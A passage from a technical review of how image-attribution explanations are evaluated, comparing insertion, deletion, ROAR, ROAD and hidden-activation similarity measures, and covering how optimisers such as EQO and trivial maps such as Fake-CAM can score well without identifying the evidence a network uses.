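Fong and Vedaldi, and separately Dabkowski and Gal, had already shown that mask optimisers are vulnerable to adversarial noise. The usual remedies were coarse or smooth masks, random changes during the search, and extra penalty terms. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduced FGVis, a method designed to produce masks that could mark single pixels, which ruled out coarse masks as a defence.

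To measure the problem, they generated explanations for classes with no visible evidence in the image. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.995, and set the least likely class as the target. The search started from a fully masked image and had no penalty on the size of the mask. For all four convolutional networks tested, it always produced an image classified as the target. In one example, the network classified a masked photograph of an agama lizard as a limousine with probability 1, and the mask consisted mainly of artificial structures.

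The problem may also affect explanations of the correct class. For the same photograph, the unprotected explanation of "agama" was much sparser than the protected one. Wagner and colleagues assume the optimiser added structures that let it keep fewer pixels.

They then repeated the experiment on an entirely black image, excluding the classes predicted for the black image and the fully masked one, which left 998 targets. The search reached all 998 on each of the four networks. With their gradient filter, which limits hidden activations to the range set by the clean input, the success rate fell to 0.1% or less.

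### Optimising the whole insertion curve

A single mask gives the evidence for one amount of retained image, whereas the insertion score averages over several. Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) to optimise several points on the insertion curve together. Unconstrained EQO, which places no limit on hidden activations, is meant to show what kind of map the insertion score rewards.

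EQO uses five masks, which replace 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the image and so retain 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For a replaced fraction $q$, the mask $\alpha_q$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha_q) = -f_y\big(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_{p}\alpha_q[p] - (1-q)N\Big|,$$

where $f_y$ is the target class's score before the softmax, $R$ is the reference and $N$ is the number of pixels. The first term rewards a high score. The second keeps the total retained area close to its target. With $\beta = 0.1$, exceeding the target by ten whole pixels costs as much as losing one unit of class score. The masks are soft, so ten pixels retained at 10% count the same as one pixel retained in full.

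The search starts with the mask that retains 10% and runs for 100 steps. It then fixes that mask and builds the 30% mask by adding a non-negative increment:

$$\alpha_{q_i} = \alpha_{q_{i+1}} + \delta_{q_i}, \qquad 0 \le \delta_{q_i} \le 1 - \alpha_{q_{i+1}}.$$

After every step, the algorithm clips the increment to this range. If a pixel has the value 0.7 in the 10% mask, its increment in the 30% mask can be at most 0.3. If a step would make the increment negative, the algorithm sets it to zero. Evidence in a smaller mask therefore stays in every larger one, as it does in an insertion test. The algorithm repeats this process for the 50%, 70% and 90% masks.

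The final map is the average of the five masks. A pixel fully retained in all five has the value 1, and one that is absent until the 50% mask and fully retained from then on has the value 0.6. The insertion test uses only the ranking of these values.

During its search, EQO draws a new random solid colour as the reference at every step. The test always uses the average colour of the training data, a grey, which is a tensor of zeros in the network's normalised colour scale. The test also replaces pixels completely, so a pattern that depends on fine shading in the soft masks would be lost.

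### Insertion and deletion scores

Zhang and McMillan compared the maps on 3,000 validation images per architecture. They used VGG16 and ResNet50 with ImageNet and CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Each cell in the table gives the insertion score followed by the deletion score. FG-VCE is a counterfactual method with some of the best insertion scores among the comparison methods. Extremal Perturbation also optimises masks, but requires them to be smooth.

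| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CUB, VGG16 | CUB, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.729 / 0.185 | 0.849 / 0.207 | 0.778 / 0.095 | 0.772 / 0.112 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 / 0.114 | 0.566 / 0.149 | 0.738 / 0.094 | 0.615 / 0.106 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.102 | 0.563 / 0.139 | 0.728 / 0.079 | 0.612 / 0.098 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 / 0.130 | 0.516 / 0.149 | 0.727 / 0.095 | 0.595 / 0.098 |
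| RISE | 0.431 / 0.103 | 0.480 / 0.125 | 0.697 / 0.082 | 0.583 / 0.085 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 / 0.039 | 0.154 / 0.065 | 0.097 / 0.033 | 0.118 / 0.050 |

EQO has the highest insertion score in all four settings. Its lead over the best comparison method is large on ImageNet but only 0.040 on the CUB bird photographs with VGG16. Its deletion score is the worst of any method on ImageNet, and ties with Extremal Perturbation for the worst on CUB with VGG16. If the top-ranked pixels were the ones the network needed, removing them first should quickly lower the probability.

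However, a poor deletion score is not a reliable warning. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion scores in the table and by far the worst insertion scores, so the two tests also disagree about ordinary methods. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, EQO's insertion score was 0.844, while the best existing method reached 0.596. EQO's deletion score was 0.184, better than Extremal Perturbation's 0.243.

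EQO's maps also look different from those of the other methods. On 100 ImageNet images with VGG16, the largest connected patch contained on average only 2.4% of the pixels in the top fifth of the map. Zhang and McMillan call a map fragmented if this share is below 25%, and all 100 maps met this definition. But the network could still be using these scattered pixels as evidence, and a high insertion score could mean that EQO found this evidence better than the other methods did. Ruling that out requires a test in which there is no evidence to find.

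### Targets induced on a black canvas

For that test, Zhang and McMillan adapted the black-image experiment from FGVis. They ran the optimiser once with each ImageNet class as the target, except the class that the network already predicts for a black image, which gave 999 trials per network. They counted a trial as a success if applying the finished perturbation made the target class the network's top prediction.

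The canvas is black, and the reference is the grey that corresponds to zero in the normalised scale. The mask can draw a picture in shades between black and grey only because the two colours differ. EQO cannot create new hues because it has one mask value per pixel, whereas FGVis has a separate value for each colour channel.

| Network | Targets reached by unconstrained EQO |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% |
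| VGG16 | 94.7% |
| ResNet50 | 97.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.5% |

The success rate measures only top predictions, not the network's confidence. Still, the canvas contained no evidence for the requested class, so all of it must have come from the perturbation. With the main version of ClipGrad, which blocks updates that push hidden activations away from their clean values, the same optimiser reached at most 0.1% of the targets.

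Work by two teams supports the black-canvas result, while the insertion results for EQO come only from Zhang and McMillan's preprint. The black canvas allows soft shading, whereas the insertion test inserts whole pixels from a real photograph. The black-canvas result proves that the optimiser can create evidence, but not how much of the 0.729 on VGG16 came from created evidence. The more direct finding is that most of EQO's insertion score remains when the channels that supported the clean prediction are switched off.

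These experiments show that a method can game the insertion score, but not that ordinary methods do. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map by a fixed formula that doesn't use the insertion score, so it can't search for a pattern of individual pixels that exploits the network. Extremal Perturbation does search, but its smooth masks rule out most such patterns, and its insertion scores are close to Grad-CAM's. The exploit matters most when a new method optimises individual pixels and its record insertion score is cited as proof that it is faithful.

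### Scores computed on unnatural images

One objection is that EQO exposes a known fault in the test images. A few scattered pixels on a grey canvas are off-distribution, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it processes photographs. On this view, removing pixels in a more natural way would fix the problem without looking inside the network.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), the test from the previous section that deletes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the classifier. The altered images then resemble the new network's training data. ROAR takes a lot of compute because it trains five networks for each combination of method and removal level. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

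ROAR also tests a new network instead of the original. The new network can learn to use features that the original ignored, so its accuracy indicates how much useful information the remaining pixels hold, but not which hidden units produced the original prediction.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids retraining by filling the gaps more carefully, which takes much less computation. Its test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Attribution methods then ranked nearly the same with and without retraining, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first.

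*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry maps, so a map can score better after blurring has removed information from it. This would complicate any attempt to test EQO with ROAD, because EQO's speckled maps might get low scores for not being blurry, regardless of how the network computes its output.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) keep the test images much closer to the originals. They point out that a network may treat a region of zeroed pixels as an additional object, and that the class probability fluctuates as pixels are removed. Their test first makes a small adversarial change to the whole image, using one gradient step that makes the correct class less likely. It then restores the original pixels in the order given by the map, and if the map is good, the probability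 of the correct class should recover quickly.

Which methods looked best depended heavily on the test. Nieradzik and colleagues compared 16 methods across 15 combinations of dataset and architecture and found that SmoothGrad performed best. In Zhang and McMillan's insertion test on ImageNet with VGG16, SmoothGrad scored 0.339, well below Grad-CAM's 0.453.

Even a small change to an image's pixels can greatly change the network's activations, which is why adversarial changes are effective. The score of Nieradzik and colleagues depends only on the network's output, so it could miss a change in how the network reaches that output.

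Zhang and McMillan address part of the objection by changing the reference. They generated maps for 500 ImageNet images with VGG16, using a zero reference and a blurred copy of the image, and scored each map with the reference used to make it. They compared unconstrained EQO with EQO using ClipGrad.

| Reference | Unconstrained EQO | EQO with ClipGrad | Average gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
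| Zero | 0.682 | 0.487 | 0.194 (0.171 to 0.217) |
| Blur | 0.888 | 0.628 | 0.260 (0.236 to 0.283) |

The advantage therefore does not come from a mismatch between the search and the test or depend on a plain background. It was even larger with the blurred copy, which preserves the photograph's colours and broad shapes, although sharp fragments on a blurred background are still unnatural. The experiment does not include in-distribution references, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the small perturbations used by Nieradzik's team or ROAD's filling might limit rerouting.

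Even if they did, natural test images would not guarantee that the output still comes from the same units as it did for the original input. In the two-unit network of the first section, the output at (1, 0) comes from a different unit than the output at (1, 1), and both could be natural inputs.

### Trivial maps with excellent scores

Some output scores are easy to game without creating an unnatural image. Average Drop multiplies the image by its map and measures the percentage fall in the class probability, so lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of images for which the probability rises. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) constructed Fake-CAM, a map equal to 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left corner, so multiplying by it barely changes the image.

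On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM, the best real method tested. Its Average Increase was also better, at 45.51% compared with 24.75%. Its deletion score was poor, at 0.329 compared with Grad-CAM's 0.111. Yet its insertion score of 0.357 was higher than Grad-CAM's 0.196, even though almost all its pixels are tied and their order is arbitrary.

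Fake-CAM fails in the opposite way to EQO. Its masked image is nearly identical to the original, so the hidden activations should barely change, but its map does not identify any evidence. A test that only rewarded closeness to the clean activations would therefore favour Fake-CAM. Such a test also needs a limit on how much of the image a map may retain.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, that includes such a limit. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

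$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{1-K} + \frac{1}{1-D}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $C$ is coherency, the similarity between the original map and a new map computed on the masked image. $K$ is complexity, the average value of the map, and $D$ is the Average Drop. Fake-CAM has a complexity of nearly 1, and its ADCC was close to zero on all six networks.

A slightly different trivial map also scores well on ADCC. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tested HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its complexity is about 0.5, so with perfect coherency and no drop, its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, about the same as Grad-CAM's score on ResNet-50. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. ROAD and ARCC, another combined measure, correctly gave it low scores.

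### Explainers trained on output scores

EQO was built to expose flaws in the insertion score, but other methods optimise output scores to produce better explanations. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to generate attribution maps. Part of the training loss rewards a high correlation between the sum of the attribution scores for a group of input features and the change in the output when that group is removed.

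The other part teaches the explainer to imitate maps from existing methods. Before training, Guo and colleagues discard near-duplicate maps and any map that falls below a threshold on one of ten faithfulness metrics, which include insertion and deletion. They then compare the trained explainer with existing methods on the same ten metrics. DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables.

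They also prove that a map with the best possible correlation for every choice of feature groups is optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such a map exists, and "optimal" refers only to changes in the output. In the two-unit network, the scores (1, 0) exactly match the effect of every removal at the input (1, 1), so they are optimal by this standard. Yet the only unit active at that input weights both features equally.

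DeepFaith is less able than EQO to exploit a network, because its explainer produces each map in a single pass and cannot run a new search for each image. It also scores whole patches of an image, and early in training it mainly imitates existing methods. Guo and colleagues compared its maps only by their effects on outputs and did not test the maps' internal faithfulness.

One of their experiments gives a weak hint of the pattern seen with EQO. On ImageNet with DeiT, training only on the output correlation gave a higher insertion score than training only on imitation (0.552 vs 0.501), but a much worse deletion score (0.380 vs 0.185). On retinal scans and film reviews, however, training only on the correlation did worse on both scores. Guo and colleagues attribute its poor results to training not converging.

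## Comparing activations layer by layer

Anyone with access to the network can record the activations of its hidden units, whereas a high output score doesn't show which units produced it. Running the network once on the clean image and once on the masked image gives two lists of activations for each layer. The distance between the lists measures how much the mask changed that layer's activations.

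### Squared error, cosine similarity and on/off agreement

Let $h$ hold the clean activations of a layer with $n$ units, and let $\tilde h$ hold the activations of the same units on the perturbed input. The mean squared error averages the squared differences. Cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors and compares their directions:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - \tilde h_j)^2, \qquad \cos(h,\tilde h) = \frac{h\cdot\tilde h}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\tilde h\rVert}.$$

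A coarser comparison ignores the size of the activations and looks only at which units are on. If $n_{\text{clean}}$ units are on for the clean input, $n_{\text{pert}}$ for the perturbed input and $n_{\text{both}}$ for both, then

$$\text{on/off agreement} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\;n_{\text{pert}}}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists of gates, where 1 means on and 0 means off. Units that are off for both inputs don't affect it.

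In the two-unit network of the first section, masking $x_2$ changed the hidden values from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The differences are 1 and −1, so the mean squared error is 1. The products 1 × 0 and 0 × 1 add up to 0, so the cosine is 0. The table compares the clean values (1, 0) with the hidden values at intermediate settings of $x_2$.

| $x_2$ | Hidden values | Squared error | Cosine | On/off agreement |
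|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $x_2 = 0.5$, the first unit has lost half its activation and the output has fallen by half, but the cosine is still 1 because the direction has not changed. Only the squared error reflects the loss. Expanding the square shows how the two measures are related:

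$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert\tilde h\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\tilde h\rVert\cos(h,\tilde h)\Big).$$

A large squared error can therefore mean that the activations changed direction, or that they kept their direction and became much larger.

Squared error also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged on every input. The first of these two layers then has activations 10 times larger and a squared error 100 times larger, but the same cosine and on/off agreement. For Grad-CAM on VGG16 with ImageNet, Zhang and McMillan report a squared error of 10.087 in the middle of the network and 0.755 at the end. The cosines at those layers are 0.541 and 0.537, so the direction changes by about the same amount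 at both. Squared errors are comparable between methods at the same layer of the same network, because the scale is the same.

Cosine has a different problem. ReLU activations are never negative, so two unrelated photographs usually have a cosine above 0. On/off agreement has the same problem. If a fraction $p$ of the units is on for each input, and the two sets of active units are unrelated, the expected agreement is about $p$. A value of 0.4 could mean substantial agreement in a layer where few units are on, or only chance overlap in a layer where 40% of them are.

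### On/off agreement in attribution-robust training

On/off agreement appeared in earlier work on protecting attribution maps from attack. An attacker can slightly change an image so that its map changes but its label stays the same. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, trained classifiers to resist this by adding a penalty of $1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))$, where IG is the Integrated Gradients map and $\tilde x$ is the attacked image.

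For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random Gaussian weights, they derive that this cosine approximately equals what they call activation consistency, which is the on/off agreement above with probabilities in place of counts. The penalty should therefore encourage a network to turn on the same units for both images.

In trained networks, the penalty raised activation consistency in every comparison, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Some increases were small. Consistency rose from 0.40 to 0.43 when Wang and Kong added the penalty to standard adversarial training on MNIST, and from 0.67 to 0.69 when they added it to MART, another adversarial training method, on Fashion-MNIST.

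Greater consistency did not always make the maps more robust. In the MNIST case, the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps fell from 0.185 to 0.158. With a third training method, TRADES, consistency increased the most, and the rank correlation on MNIST rose from 0.213 to 0.454. The derivation assumes random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a close relationship in a trained network. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST levels aren't comparable, since the networks may have had different shares of active units.

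### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to find an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Researchers use these images to work out what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes these images the same way it processes photographs.

They visualised units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network for ImageNet, because each of these units corresponds to a known class. At every layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations for two images, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. They then set the result against two baselines:

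$$S = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the average similarity between a class's visualisations and its photographs, $s_{\text{same}}$ the similarity between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ the similarity between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, for example, $S$ would be 0.2. A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do, so $S$ has a chance level of zero, unlike the raw similarity.

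Over the first two thirds of the network, $S$ was close to 0. In most of these layers, a picture optimised to look like a cat to the network produced activations about as similar to those for cat photographs as photographs of pizza or aeroplanes did. The similarity rose in the last third. Ordinary cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result.

The late rise in similarity is weak evidence of a shared pathway, because the optimiser raised the class unit directly and so activations in the layers just before it had to become more like those for the class. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in later layers can come from different activations in earlier ones. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colours and edges, but the mismatch extended to layers that earlier research had associated with parts of objects.

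The measurements cover ten randomly chosen classes and one network. The team estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would alone have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled the pairs.

One possible explanation is that visualisations are simply off-distribution. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs of the same class within these collections still produced much more similar activations than pairs of a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph did.

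This control is weaker than it seems because both photographs in each pair come from the same unfamiliar collection. It shows that the network processes two unfamiliar photographs of the same class similarly, but not that it processes an unfamiliar photograph like a familiar one. Geirhos and colleagues do not rule out that visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

### Two routes in one network

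Geirhos and colleagues got the idea for this test from a circuit that they built to have two separate routes. It uses an existing unit $F$ that responds to feathers, an existing unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and a detector $E$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. The new unit $A$ is the sum of two others:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C,$$

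where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $C = F$, and unit $A$ responds to feathers. While someone is visualising $A$, $E = 0$, so $B = D$ and $C = 0$, and the optimiser draws a doughnut.

The team built this circuit into every last-layer unit of Inception-V1 and permuted all the visualisations. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.5% of the time. Testing the network on photographs would reveal almost nothing about the route the visualisations take through it.

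In a second method, which needs no detector, the team added units to ResNet-50. These units stay off for photographs but turn on when activations are unusually strong, as they usually are for optimised images. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while accuracy did not change. Bareeva and colleagues later manipulated visualisations by fine-tuning the network.

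These constructions prove that one network can process photographs and optimised images through different units. They don't show how often this happens without deliberate changes to a network, so the measurements on the unmodified Inception-V1 matter. Those measurements may also help explain a finding by Borowski and colleagues that people learn more about a unit's responses from natural images than from visualisations.

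### Masked photographs on VGG16 and ResNet50

An insertion test shows the network real pixels on a plain canvas, unlike a visualisation, which is built from noise. Zhang and McMillan compared the hidden activations for these masked images with the clean activations and averaged the two similarity measures along the insertion path. The remaining results on masked images in this section come only from their preprint.

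The table gives the cosine followed by the squared error at the last convolutional block. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | CUB, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | CUB, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.640 / 0.573 | 0.813 / 0.355 | 0.708 / 0.495 | 0.826 / 0.320 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 / 0.755 | 0.759 / 0.461 | 0.701 / 0.505 | 0.822 / 0.326 |
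| Extremal Perturbation | 0.583 / 0.671 | 0.772 / 0.436 | 0.661 / 0.577 | 0.805 / 0.358 |
| RISE | 0.561 / 0.731 | 0.754 / 0.478 | 0.654 / 0.588 | 0.805 / 0.354 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.491 / 0.862 | 0.708 / 0.596 | 0.627 / 0.629 | 0.762 / 0.426 |
| Saliency | 0.370 / 0.984 | 0.588 / 0.824 | 0.546 / 0.736 | 0.648 / 0.611 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 / 1.173 | 0.266 / 1.438 | 0.485 / 0.817 | 0.510 / 0.833 |
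| Unconstrained EQO | 0.344 / 3.619 | 0.480 / 3.437 | 0.592 / 1.494 | 0.699 / 1.058 |

Among the existing methods, the Grad-CAM family, RISE and Extremal Perturbation stay closest to the clean activations in all four settings and on both measures, followed by SmoothGrad, then saliency maps, then Integrated Gradients. The order within the leading group depends on the network. Extremal Perturbation stays closer than Grad-CAM on VGG16, but Grad-CAM stays closer on ResNet50. Zhang and McMillan give no confidence intervals for these values, so differences of a few thousandths shouldn't be used to rank the methods.

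Unconstrained EQO has the largest squared error in every setting, but its cosine similarity to the clean activations is always higher than that of Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50, it is also higher than that of saliency maps. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, therefore departs further in direction from the clean activations than EQO, an optimiser built to exploit the insertion score.

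The relation between the two measures explains this. Let $m$ be the mean square of the clean activations, which is also the squared error from switching off every unit in the block. For a given cosine, the squared error is at least $m(1-\cos^2)$. Grad-CAM++ has a squared error of 0.573 and a cosine of 0.640 for VGG16 on ImageNet, so $m$ is at most about 0.573/(1 − 0.640²) = 0.97. EQO's error of 3.619 is almost four times that bound.

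Its masked images must therefore produce much stronger activations than the clean image does, with a vector at least about twice as long. This estimate is rough because it treats averages over many images as if they came from a single image, but it fits the observation by Geirhos and colleagues that optimised images tend to produce unusually strong activations.

The low cosine similarity between Integrated Gradients' activations and the clean ones is weak evidence of rerouting, because the method's insertion score on VGG16 with ImageNet is only 0.098. The network gives the class a low probability for most of the insertion path, so there is little recovered output for another route to explain. EQO's activations also differ greatly from the clean ones, but it has the highest insertion score of all the methods. A large difference in activations suggests rerouting only when the network still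 predicts the class. To infer rerouting, Zhang and McMillan also require a high pathway independence ratio ρ and target predictions from a black image.

### From early layers to late ones

Comparing EQO with Integrated Gradients at each layer shows where their activations begin to differ. The table compares them at the end of each of VGG16's five convolutional blocks on ImageNet. The last column divides EQO's squared error by that of Integrated Gradients, which removes the effect of the layer's scale.

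| Block | Cosine, Grad-CAM | Cosine, Integrated Gradients | Cosine, EQO | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.441 | 0.458 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.416 | 0.408 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.405 | 0.374 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.485 | 0.332 | 0.309 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.537 | 0.260 | 0.344 | 3.09 |

In the first block, Integrated Gradients is slightly further from the clean activations than EQO on both measures. EQO's relative error then grows at every step, as does the ratio on CUB, which rises from 0.92 to 2.39. The difference between the exploit and an ordinary scattered map builds up as the signal moves through the network.

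The cosines follow a different pattern. EQO has a lower cosine than Integrated Gradients in blocks 2 to 4 but a higher one in block 5, where EQO's cosine rises and that of Integrated Gradients falls. Some of the class's usual activations may return in block 5 because it is the last block, closest to the class scores, and EQO's masked images produce the right class. The measurements can't confirm this because they don't identify which units changed.

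On ResNet50, the methods' squared errors are very close together in the first three stages. On ImageNet, the errors of the existing methods and EQO range from 0.021 to 0.046 in the first stage, from 0.021 to 0.033 in the second and from 0.011 to 0.015 in the third. In the last stage, they range from 0.491 to 1.494. Zhang and McMillan suggest that the network's normalisation and its residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it, may compress the early differences, but they tested neither explanation.

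Some of the compression comes from the scale of the activations. In the first stage, EQO's error is about twice Grad-CAM's, a difference that looks negligible only because the errors in the last stage are much larger. The ratio is smallest in the third stage, at about 1.4. At every early stage, the gap in cosine between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is far larger than the gap between Integrated Gradients and EQO. In the third stage, for example, the cosine is 0.591 for Grad-CAM, 0.464 for Integrated Gradients and 0.454 for EQO.

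Methods in the Grad-CAM family score almost the same in ResNet50's early stages. In the first stage on ImageNet, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both have a squared error of 0.021 and a cosine of 0.820. Their cosines differ by only 0.007 at the end of the network. On VGG16, the gap is 0.032 in the first block and more than 0.1 in the last.

The final cosines are higher on the CUB bird photographs than on ImageNet for every method, although the difference is small for Integrated Gradients on VGG16 (0.266 on CUB and 0.260 on ImageNet). The higher cosines may reflect a higher chance level rather than more faithful explanations, because a CUB network has to separate only birds and may respond similarly to any two bird images. The two baselines that Geirhos and colleagues used would settle this, but Zhang and McMillan did not measure the similarity between different clean images.

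### Other architectures

Zhang and McMillan tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on 500 images and reported one value per method without naming the layer. EQO has a cosine of 0.294, compared with 0.728 for Grad-CAM and 0.713 for RISE. Its squared error is 0.149, about three times theirs.

For the transformer DeiT-Small, they measured only the output of the last attention module. EQO again comes last on both measures, with a cosine of 0.826 and a squared error of 0.260. But the five existing methods tested there have cosines between 0.858 and 0.871, so EQO is only 0.032 below the nearest one. Neither comparison includes Integrated Gradients or saliency maps, so we don't know whether those two methods would have lower cosines than EQO on these networks too.

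Output measures can rank architectures differently. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They evaluated 90 models, taking each architecture at ten stages of training on three of the subsets. They assessed Grad-CAM with Faithfulness Correlation, which correlates the importance of removed features with the change in the prediction, and found no consistent trend with accuracy on any architecture.

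Göller and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny give more faithful explanations than VGG16. They plot this gap for CRAFT, which breaks a network's activations into concepts and estimates how much each one contributes to the prediction. Removing CRAFT's most important concepts affected the predictions of the two newer networks more than those of VGG16. The conclusion doesn't carry over to Grad-CAM because it is a different method.

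They did find a clear difference in how much Grad-CAM maps change under slight input noise, with the most change on VGG16 and the least on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Zhang and McMillan's cosines for Grad-CAM follow a matching order, at 0.537 for VGG16, 0.701 for ResNet50 and 0.728 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

This is not confirmation, because the cosines come from different networks with different chance levels, and Göller and colleagues did not compare hidden activations. A map can also change under noise because a few gates flip and the gradient jumps, even if the activations hardly change.

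### The texture of the mask

All these comparisons use images masked in the order given by a map, so they measure the effect of the mask's shape as well as its content. Grad-CAM keeps a few large regions, while Integrated Gradients and EQO keep scattered pixels, each of which creates edges against the grey canvas that were not in the photograph.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. A row has eight pixels, all with the value 1, and a filter computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_{i+1})$ for each neighbouring pair. The filter is active only where the value drops from left to right, so its seven activations on the clean row are all 0. Both masks below keep four pixels and set the others to 0.

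| Masked row | Filter's activations | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 0.57 |

The scattered mask has four times the error, although every pixel in the row is equally informative.

The VGG16 results suggest that this effect is large in practice. The first block ends at the second convolutional layer, where each unit depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, much too small to recognise most objects. The methods already fall into two groups at this layer. On ImageNet, the Grad-CAM family, RISE and Extremal Perturbation have cosines between 0.68 and 0.71, while SmoothGrad, saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and EQO have cosines between 0.44 and 0.51. A gap this early can't be due to differences in how the network recognises the class, but it could be due to differences in texture. This early gap may partly explain the low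 cosines of scattered maps in later layers.

Texture is a less convincing explanation for EQO's squared error. EQO and Integrated Gradients disturb the first block about equally, but by the last block EQO's error is three times as large. Their masks could differ in something that affects only later layers, such as how the retained pixels are spaced.

A random ranking of the pixels would help to separate these explanations, since it would produce a scattered mask with no information about the class. Zhang and McMillan report no activation values for such a ranking. Their random control chooses hidden channels rather than pixels, to check the ablation test behind ρ. Adding ClipGrad to EQO does not separate the explanations either, because it raises the final cosine on VGG16 to 0.688 but also makes the maps much less fragmented.

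A stricter control would mask one photograph using the map made for another. The mask would keep the method's usual texture but mark the wrong pixels. If it shifted the activations as far from the clean ones as the correct mask does, texture would be enough to explain the distance.

### Similar activations with different effects

Even with a control for texture, comparing activations would not show which of the changes matter to the prediction. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with an activation of 1 on the clean input, and the class score depends on only one of them. Switching off that unit removes the entire score, but the cosine with the clean activations is still 0.995 and the mean squared error is 0.01. Switching off the other 99 units leaves the score unchanged, but the cosine falls to 0.1 and the mean squared error rises to 0.99.

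## Removing the units that supported the original prediction

Ablation would immediately identify the important unit in a layer like that. The same test works on a masked image, by finding the units that produced the clean prediction and switching them off while the network processes the masked image. If the output falls, it depended on those units; otherwise, other units are producing it.

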